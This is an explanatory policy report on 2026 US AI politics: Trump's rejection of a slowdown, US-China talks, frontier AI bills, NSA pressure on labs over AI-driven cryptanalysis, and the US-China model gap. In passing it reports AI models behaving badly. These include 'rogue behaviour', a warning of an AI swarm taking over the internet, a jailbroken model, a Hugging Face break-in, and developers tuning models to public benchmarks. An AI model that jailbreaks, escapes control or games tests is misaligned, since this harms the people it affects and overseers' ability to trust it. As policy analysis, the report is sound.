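Reporters asked Trump about the proposal the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He allowed that there could be guardrails, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who, he said, were describing things that would not happen (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A day later, in a phone call that Huang took on stage at a conference, Trump called the fears "a hoax". On social media he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart" president.

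Trump therefore gave two reasons for refusing: that a slowdown would help China, and that the danger did not exist. If he believed the second, he had no reason to slow the labs even if China had no AI industry. He also disliked regulation in general and saw AI as a source of economic growth. He would probably have refused even without competition from China, so his refusal is weak evidence that China made the difference. It is better evidence that he found competition with China a persuasive way to explain the decision.

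Other Republicans gave the China argument more weight. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, accepted that AI needed "some guardrails" so that it "doesn't run away", but he said that losing the American edge over China would itself threaten national security. Johnson's position means judging how much safety a given delay would add, while Trump's does not because he saw little danger from AI.

Amodei and Trump agreed that the United States was ahead but disagreed about how to use the lead. Amodei thought it gave American labs time to make their models safer. Aschenbrenner had similarly proposed using part of a two-year lead for a pause. Trump treated the lead as something to protect. On 26 September he told reporters that people who wanted to slow AI development were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China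 AI efforts* (2026). But a large lead is a weaker reason to refuse a short delay than a narrow one would be, because the delay puts less of the lead at risk.

In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) supported Trump's conclusion, writing that his instincts on technology were often correct and that he was right about who would win. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but asked what leading in AI means, including in which abilities, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not win a war by itself, because manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. Bauschard directed these questions at Amodei, who also believes that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous. They apply at least as well to Trump, who did not explain what winning would involve.

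### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump made his remarks about brakes just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping in Washington. The two governments had agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. The dialogue's name came from Trump, who prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The governments also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

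Bessent, who had put talks with China on hold until Trump signed the June order, focused on the channel in meetings the weekend before the summit. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could help stop the two governments from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, which is useful even between countries competing as hard as they can. It would not slow AI development in either country.

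Trump ruled out closer cooperation. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he told reporters the day after the White House announced the agreement. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed any global regulation that could constrain AI. At the same meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

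Xi's appeal does not prove that China would have slowed down. A country that is behind gains from any agreement that holds back the leader, and it can make a speech without giving anything up. But an American official who refuses to slow down because China will not do so has a reason to find out whether that is true. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who resigned over the risks of AI, hoped that Chinese researchers who saw the same problems would support a mutual slowdown. Trump answered in September that he would "rather not integrate" because the United States was ahead, a reason that would apply even if China kept every promise.

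### How Amodei's November proposal handles China

Amodei set out the contents of a possible law on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles:

- Developers assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators work inside the labs.
- A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human control.
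- Labs and government pace the development of the most capable models.

The government could block risky training. Under Amodei's speed limit, a lab might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Trump's June order can delay only a model's release, not the lab's own use of it for research.

He still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He thus accepts much of the race argument and disputes only how fast the United States must develop AI.

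How long the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead. In September Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, which he believed labs could gain through coordination without giving up the American lead. In January he had reportedly put that lead at "many years" (TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026)). If he was right, a delay of a year or two would leave the United States ahead. But if Chinese labs are only months behind, the same delay would let them overtake unless they slowed down as well. A single wait of 60 to 90 days is much less risky, but four such waits could add up to 8 to 12 months, less any time that labs could use for other work.

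This is why Amodei combines the slowdown with export controls on chips. If China cannot get enough chips, its labs advance more slowly, and American labs can take more time without falling behind. Anthropic had argued for the controls well before it called for a slowdown. Chhabra (2025), its head of national security policy, told senators that of the factors within American control that could let China close the gap, access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important.

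Amodei wants Washington to seek China's cooperation on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so American negotiators could not offer Beijing more chips in return for a slowdown. China might still agree for its own safety, but its leaders could also suspect that the talks were really meant to preserve American dominance, especially since Amodei says openly that democracies must stay ahead.

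Anthropic also slowed some of its own work without waiting for a law. It delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller experiments would continue in the meantime. The estimate suggests that one company can do little alone, and that the delay posed almost no risk to the American lead.

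People who worry about AI more than Amodei does were also dissatisfied. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserted that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs, but did not argue for it.

### Do the labs want rules for commercial reasons?

David Sacks, now co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, said that Amodei's September proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. Strict rules could protect the leading labs because they can afford auditors and lawyers that a new competitor cannot. Axios reports that Sacks used the same phrase for the November plan. He also argued that the labs could slow down whenever they liked and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He thought they were partly worried about lawsuits, because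 they could owe enormous damages if one of their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

Sacks's charge is hard to reconcile with Trump's. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would bankrupt the leading labs, the labs can't be seeking them for profit. The argument about lawsuits also fits poorly with the claim that the danger is a hoax, since a lab would owe damages only if its model could do serious harm. A lab's fear of liability may be selfish, but it is some evidence that the lab takes the danger seriously.

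Anthropic does have much to gain from favourable rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was winning the commercial race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and saw a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the technology more dangerous. He objects to letting the industry police itself, but does not conclude that the government should leave AI alone. A binding law would partly meet his objection, although Amodei would still have helped to design it.

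Another commercial argument concerns Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying an American lab. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big US labs are warning about risk just as these cheaper models reduce their commercial advantage. If lawmakers restricted these models as dangerous, American labs would lose some of their cheapest competitors.

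But this depends on whom the rules cover. A law that applied only to American frontier labs would raise their costs and let Chinese developers undercut them. The labs would benefit only if the law also kept Chinese models out of the American market, or if customers avoided models that had not passed the required tests. Amodei said in January that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor. If so, Chinese competition would be a weak motive for his proposals, but he was also promoting his company at the time.

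The timing is weak evidence too. Amodei testified in favour of regulation before the Senate in July 2023, long before Anthropic led the market or faced much Chinese competition. He also says that his company has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The labs answer Sacks's point about permission by saying that a company that slows down alone mostly loses business to its rivals. Sacks is right that no law stops a single lab from slowing down, but there is a legal obstacle to agreeing on a common pace with competitors, which is why Amodei asked for the waiver.

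Commercial interest more clearly explains how companies talk about China. The chip controls that Anthropic wants would weaken its Chinese rivals, Nvidia's opposition to new limits protects its sales, and Altman's 2017 warning about a Chinese AGI project supported a request for public money. The warnings could be sincere, but each company has stressed the version of the race that suits its business. The call for a slowdown fits this pattern less well, because labs that want to avoid regulation would do better to exaggerate the Chinese threat than to ask for limits on themselves.

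### Voluntary promises backed by threats

Despite Trump's refusal, the administration did not leave the labs alone. On 29 September, 16 days after his remarks in Ireland, the White House presented both an executive order on "super intelligence" and its accord with the six companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the labs instead of regulating them.

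The accord covered how labs supervise their models but did not address how quickly they develop them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was still considering whether to make the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Amodei welcomed the accord because it also encouraged labs to let evaluators in, which was the first step of his own plan.

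Trump created the Super Intelligence Force five days later. It brings together the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the Federal Trade Commission, which suggests that it has several purposes. The commission enforces competition law, so it has a say over the kind of coordination that Amodei wanted. The task force's order to report rogue behaviour by AI models addressed a danger that Trump had dismissed three weeks earlier.

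In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's member of the task force, said in an interview that the government would use a range of executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that did not cooperate (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). The labs had good reason to believe him, because he had written the memo behind Anthropic's blacklisting and Commerce had quickly forced a model off the market with the June controls.

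Michael made cooperation the condition, not better protection against foreign access, which suggests that he valued the controls partly as a way to make companies obey. Cooperation with Washington may still affect the risk that a lab's technology reaches the wrong foreign users, for example if the lab refuses to say who has access to its models. Officials could use companies' obedience for safety, if they wanted reports of dangerous behaviour, or for mobilisation, if they wanted fewer restrictions on the military's use of AI.

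ChinaTalk, a publication on technology and China, had quoted the analyst Chris McGuire in June as saying that the release of Mythos caused "a sea change in Washington on AI policy". He thought the administration had already abandoned a policy of letting the private sector "rip". Trump's reply to Amodei is consistent with that view, because the president rejected a general limit on the pace of AI but his officials kept the power to stop an individual lab. A general limit would have slowed every American company and tied the government to a published standard. Threats against one company at a time give up less of the American lead and let officials decide when to act.

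### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals for frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up evaluations, in addition to the new Commerce regulator, which could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Trump has tried to remove.

| Proposal | Backers | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
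| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | One Republican among its supporters | Government evaluators work inside labs, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

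The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei proposed. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which seems to cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The MONITOR Act focuses on release, which could keep a model with dangerous hacking abilities from the public but would not by itself prevent harm from a model still being tested. The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a dangerous model without first setting standards that every lab must meet, so a lot would depend on the regulator's judgement.

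A regulator could use these powers to approve models, place evaluators in labs or block a release even if China had no AI industry, and a developer would be liable whether its model harmed Americans or Chinese people. The bills therefore fit a safety rationale much better than a policy of denying China technology. Members who wanted to act against China could do so more directly through the chip measures that the House put into the defence bill.

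Competition with China is more useful to the bills' opponents. Johnson's worry about America losing its edge applies most strongly to the SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities, because those limits would hold back American labs and could not bind Chinese ones. It applies less to liability or evaluators, which cost money but need not delay research for long. People who sincerely worry about China might therefore resist the three proposals to different degrees, while someone who opposes all regulation could use the same argument against each.

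The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to take effect, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. Amodei's warning about a swarm that could take over the internet concerned an earlier period, between March and September 2027.

### The midterm elections

Trump refused to slow AI less than two months before elections in which the technology had become a major issue. Americans in both parties objected to data centers over electricity bills, water supplies and lost farmland. Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI safety, child protection and job losses. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for "decisive action now so that we can slow down". Most Republican voters in the Future of Life Institute's poll had also wanted government safety tests.

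Trump continued to support data centers even as candidates in both parties distanced themselves from them, and he mocked fears that many of his own voters shared. He seems to have accepted some electoral risk to keep AI development moving fast. This makes it more likely that he sincerely opposed a slowdown, but it does not show whether his reason was China, economic growth or his closeness to technology executives.

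The accord fits an electoral motive better, since it came shortly before the vote and imposed no legal duty on any company. But the government's pressure continued after the November election, which suggests that votes were not the only reason for it. In December the White House was still holding the companies to a deadline for hiring auditors. Trump also continued to oppose a slowdown after the campaign, rejecting global rules in Shenzhen about two weeks after the vote.

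Democrats had their own electoral reasons. They could blame Republicans for inaction, as Jeffries did when he criticised Republican leaders for letting members go home for the rest of September. Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes an observer who thought voters had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". Voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats, so the result alone does not show how much AI mattered to them.

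Schiff and the backers of the SAFE AI Act presented their proposals after the election, too late to win votes in that campaign. They may have been preparing for the new Congress or the 2028 presidential election. Amodei published his principles in the same period, but Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Trump has said that a slowdown would help China, and even a Democratic Congress would need his signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto, to impose one.

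## The NSA's requests on code-breaking research and its private review of models

Trump publicly rejected a general slowdown of AI in September 2026. By early December, his administration had reportedly asked leading labs, through the NSA, to pause code-breaking research because their newest models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The NSA both breaks codes and defends against code-breaking, so it could have had reasons to make this request even without a Chinese rival.

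### Why a mathematical discovery can weaken encryption

Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met exchange secret messages online. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key that unlocks it. The two keys are mathematically related, so an attacker could in principle work out the private key from the public one. The system is safe only if this would take too long to be practical.

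In RSA, one of the two most common systems, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes trial and error. RSA-2048 uses a product about 617 digits long, and no published method can factor a number that large on an ordinary computer quickly enough to be useful. But nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. Three months before the NSA did, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions and that AI might break it.

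The other common system uses elliptic curves. The best published attack on a standard 256-bit curve needs about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which would take a computer running a trillion steps a second ten billion billion years. A method that needed only 2<sup>64</sup> steps would take the same computer seven months, or a thousand such computers about five hours.

A mathematical weakness in an encryption system is harder to deal with than the software flaws that Mythos finds. A programmer can repair a faulty program, but a mathematical weakness affects every program that uses the system, and the only remedy is to replace the system. Replacing it doesn't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a press release in which the NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

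Governments were already planning to replace RSA and elliptic curves, because a powerful quantum computer could break both. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, has chosen "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics, and Trump signed an order in June 2026 to speed up the move to them.

### What the labs found

Anthropic published its first code-breaking results on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). It describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature system. They also improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher that encrypts and decrypts data with the same key. Neither result affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack on a weaker version of HAWK ran in a few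 hours, so anyone with the code could check it.

On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, on a theoretical attack against two of NIST's new standards. The attack would need a quantum computer that does not yet exist. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the NSA has not announced any plan to abandon ML-KEM, one of the two standards.

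The findings that led to the NSA's warning are different and remain secret. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. VandeHei reports that Google had also told the government about fast progress, though to a lesser extent. No lab had cracked encryption, but the labs thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

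Neither the companies nor the government has named the weak systems. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably much weaker than experts had thought, and that an attack would not need a quantum computer. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that a source told the security expert Bruce Schneier that one of these curves was "broken". Cryptographers often call a system broken if an attack needs fewer steps than expected, even if the attack is still impractical. Two people told the *Financial Times* that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, which fits Valsorda's guess.

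### The reported request and the official statements

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Three days later VandeHei, also without naming a source, reported that the Trump administration had asked for a pause and said it was unclear whether every lab had agreed. The two reports may rely on the same people, so the second only weakly corroborates the first.

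OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. In mid-November its chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff not to use the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The NSA made its request around the same time, and it is unclear which came first. If the reported timing is right, Anthropic published its papers on post-quantum standards some weeks after the request. Either the NSA was not worried about theoretical attacks that need a quantum computer, or Anthropic did not accept a complete pause.

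On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. Its guidance tells them to find and remove several older methods, including some that protect ordinary websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that these systems already faced a deadline on 1 January, which may partly explain the timing. But the NSA cited the labs' discoveries, and VandeHei reports that it issued the warning sooner than even the companies expected.

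The NSA also issued a statement that day with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), denying that there was an "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call to upgrade. The combination of urgent advice and a calm assessment confused many people. Investors sold bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that, according to experts, there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

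The labs issued their 5 December statement as part of a joint effort with the government to calm the public. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026) that nobody's bank account was being drained and nobody needed to hoard food. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, urged the labs to act responsibly, "as they committed" in the September accord. He called their cooperation with the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security".

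Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether the NSA had asked them to pause. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so their silence may have been part of an agreement. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. But they defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities, which suggests they accepted secrecy without promising to stop all research.

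On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a request and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett. Even if the agency did ask for a pause, that need not have slowed AI in general, because the labs could still train their next models at full speed if a few researchers stopped working on encryption. Those models would probably become better at code-breaking by becoming better at mathematics.

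### The private review of unreleased models

VandeHei makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He names no models and cites no source, so outsiders cannot tell whether "several" includes publicly known cases such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

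Other evidence makes private reviews plausible but does not confirm any rejection. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said publicly in August that "we want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). He would not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary tests. On 5 August, Tucker reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy (*As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). Officials had met the labs the day before to discuss the testing framework, so these measures may have been part of that framework.

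If the NSA did reject a model, it is unclear what legal power it used, since the June order made the reviews voluntary. The agency may only have advised a lab not to release the model. But after the shutdown of Fable 5 and Michael's threat to use export controls, a lab could reasonably treat such advice as an order.

VandeHei does not know why the administration keeps the reviews secret. One possible reason is that announcing a model had failed would tell hackers and foreign spies what it could do. Another is that Trump had promised not to license AI and had called fears about it a hoax, so news of rejected models would have embarrassed him. The government could publish how many models it had reviewed and how many it had held back without revealing dangerous details. It has not done so, which is some evidence that security is not the only reason, though intelligence agencies often keep even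 harmless figures secret.

The June order also lets the NSA director decide when to share test results with developers and researchers. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office argues that sharing such findings openly helps future research. Secrecy directly harms safety here, because a lab can't easily fix a fault that the government won't describe.

### What different motives would predict

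The NSA might have wanted to protect everyone who uses encryption, to keep the research from China, or to keep a code-breaking advantage for itself. Each aim would lead it to handle the discoveries somewhat differently.

| | Protecting all users | Keeping the research from China | Keeping an advantage for the NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Early, with enough detail for people to replace weak systems | Possible, but without details that would help China find the attack | Late or never, because targets would also upgrade |
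| Research at the labs | Continues, so that defenders learn what to replace | Pauses, or continues under heavy security | Moves into a classified programme |
| Who sees the results | NIST and the companies that run encryption | As few people as possible | The NSA's code-breakers |
| After most users have upgraded | Researchers publish the method | Secrecy matters much less | The method stays secret, because it can still unlock old recordings |

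The public warning is the best evidence that the NSA wanted to protect users. If foreign governments stop using a weak system, the agency can no longer attack it to read their new messages. Officials also risked a rushed upgrade, which Soghoian warns could be expensive and take important systems down. But the NSA may not have been able to keep the secret, since at least two companies had made discoveries independently and rumours were spreading. An agency that wanted an advantage might have issued the same warning once it expected to lose that advantage.

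Secrecy about the details is not clear evidence that competition with China is the motive. Security researchers normally hide a flaw until users have had time to fix it, because criminals could exploit it too. It is more telling that NIST, the civilian agency responsible for the standards, has said so little. Soghoian notes that its statement of 3 December names no weak systems and does not seem to address the private disclosures. He also understands that the outside experts who know the details are "sworn to secrecy". Companies need to know which systems to replace first, and the NSA's guidance gave them only hints.

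The plan for a small team could serve any of the three aims. If the NSA feared only theft, a full halt would have been safer, because there would be less to steal. Letting a few people continue makes sense if the agency wanted to know how serious the weaknesses were, but their work could also have turned the labs' discovery into a working attack for American intelligence. To tell the aims apart, outsiders would need to know whether the team would report to the NSA's code-breakers or to its defenders, and whether NIST would receive the results.

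The agency has the same conflict of interest in its own work. Soghoian recalls that documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed it had secretly weakened some hardware and encryption standards. He raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses the labs found. If it did, a pause at the labs would have protected its secret. There is no public evidence of this, but there probably would be none even if it were true. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws its agencies find, but Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy and thinks it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics behind encryption.

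The direct evidence about China is one sentence in VandeHei's article, which reports "one fear among intel officials" that China could steal the research. The three agencies' joint statement mentions only "cybercriminals and our adversaries". The NSA similarly says its new Super Intelligence Security Center is meant to protect American AI from adversaries seeking "a military and economic advantage". China is the most obvious adversary, but Russia also has skilled code-breakers, and criminals could use a stolen method against banks, so the NSA would probably have wanted secrecy and faster upgrades even without a Chinese rival. Fear of Chinese theft may better explain why it wanted the research itself to pause, especially if it did not trust the labs' security.

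Retaliation is a poor explanation for the request, because the NSA reportedly made it to both Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted, and OpenAI, which had much better relations with the administration.

### Would a pause have helped?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on cryptography, argues against slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that experts make encryption stronger by trying to break it. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. She co-founded an encryption company, Duality Technologies, but her argument matches long-standing practice in the field, where people trust a system because many experts have failed to break it.

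In July, Green wrote that because the world was already moving to new systems, this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A flaw in a new standard is much easier to fix if it is found before billions of devices depend on that standard.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their own statement and added that "American labs are not the only research labs". Trump similarly argued against a general slowdown on the grounds that American restraint will not stop others. Here the labs used that argument to defend their research, while the government reportedly wanted them to hold back. The reported request for a pause suggests that, in this case, officials put secrecy ahead of speed in the competition with China.

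Goldwasser's argument is stronger if rivals can find the weaknesses themselves than if they would have to steal them, because a pause leaves less to steal. According to the labs' statement, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which suggests that anyone with a good enough model can make such discoveries fairly easily. If a Chinese lab is only months from having one, a pause would delay it little and leave American defenders knowing less about what to replace. If China is years behind, a pause could keep it from getting the attack until most important systems have changed. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027.

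## How close Chinese models are, and whether US actions follow the gap

A pause in code-breaking research gains more time if Chinese labs are far from making the same discoveries. Most estimates put the best Chinese models two to ten months behind the best publicly available American models. If officials pressure American labs because of China, we might expect them to act when a new Chinese model seems to narrow that gap.

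### How researchers turn test scores into months

A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, stops being useful once the best models get almost everything right. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one score, such as the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. To express a gap in months, they find when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score.

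The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gave it 151.6 points. The first American model on Epoch's list to score at least that much was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months (153 days) behind. But given Epoch's margin of error, Kimi K2.6's score could be anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, it would have been more than eight months behind, and at the top, it would have been ahead of every American model then on the list.

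Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI has its own scale, on which an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten (NIST, 2026). A model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time with 400 more points.

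*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the smallest recent estimate, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. A gap measured this way grows by a day each day until the next release, so an estimate made just after a Chinese launch will look unusually small.

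### Chinese models since DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Raschka puts it 130 days behind the American lead, further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release. In September 2025 CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models and found that they lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The cost finding was the most surprising, because DeepSeek was known for cheap models. CAISI is part of the government, and its findings support the administration's goal of getting other countries to use American AI, but Epoch's independent tests also show DeepSeek behind.

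CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, and later said the same of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, four days after Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 impressed people in Silicon Valley by matching Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks a model carries out by itself.

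Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 on 16 July. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points, about level with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and three points below Fable 5. Government tests of its hacking abilities found a much wider gap. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two of these tests:

- The testers gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and asked it to write working attacks. It never gained the power to run any code it liked on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
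- In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven.

These results matter for the June export controls. Anthropic had shown that an earlier Kimi model could find the same flaws that the jailbroken Fable found, suggesting there was little left to keep from China. But a month later the best Chinese model still could not do the hardest tasks that American models could. A policy of keeping those abilities from China would therefore have had a purpose, if the jailbreak really gave access to them.

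The gap between American and Chinese models may be smaller for an ordinary criminal than the tests suggest. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, but with safeguards on, the models would refuse many requests from the public. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Z.ai narrowed the gap in August with GLM-5.3. The company's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show it slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at turning them into attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. By then Epoch had also used it to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users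 received the fixes.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) says that no open-weight model had ever scored so well against the best closed ones.

### Why the estimates differ

Four days after that launch, Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests, and the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the new score (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro still came first in one test of work at a computer terminal, but it scored 37% on a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5.

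Developers can train their models, deliberately or by accident, on public test questions but not on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones. This fits the suspicion that some developers prepare their models for well-known tests. The change at Artificial Analysis is weaker evidence for it, because the company also added more scientific research tasks, and Chinese models may be worse at those.

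Cost affects the comparison too. Opus 5.5 scores 58 points at about $10 a task, but only 35 at its lowest effort setting, which costs $0.98 a task. In July, Kimi K3 came within three points of Fable 5 at about a third of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis. Cost may matter a lot to a business choosing a model, but it probably won't matter much to an intelligence service planning one important attack, so the gap at maximum effort is the better guide for national security.

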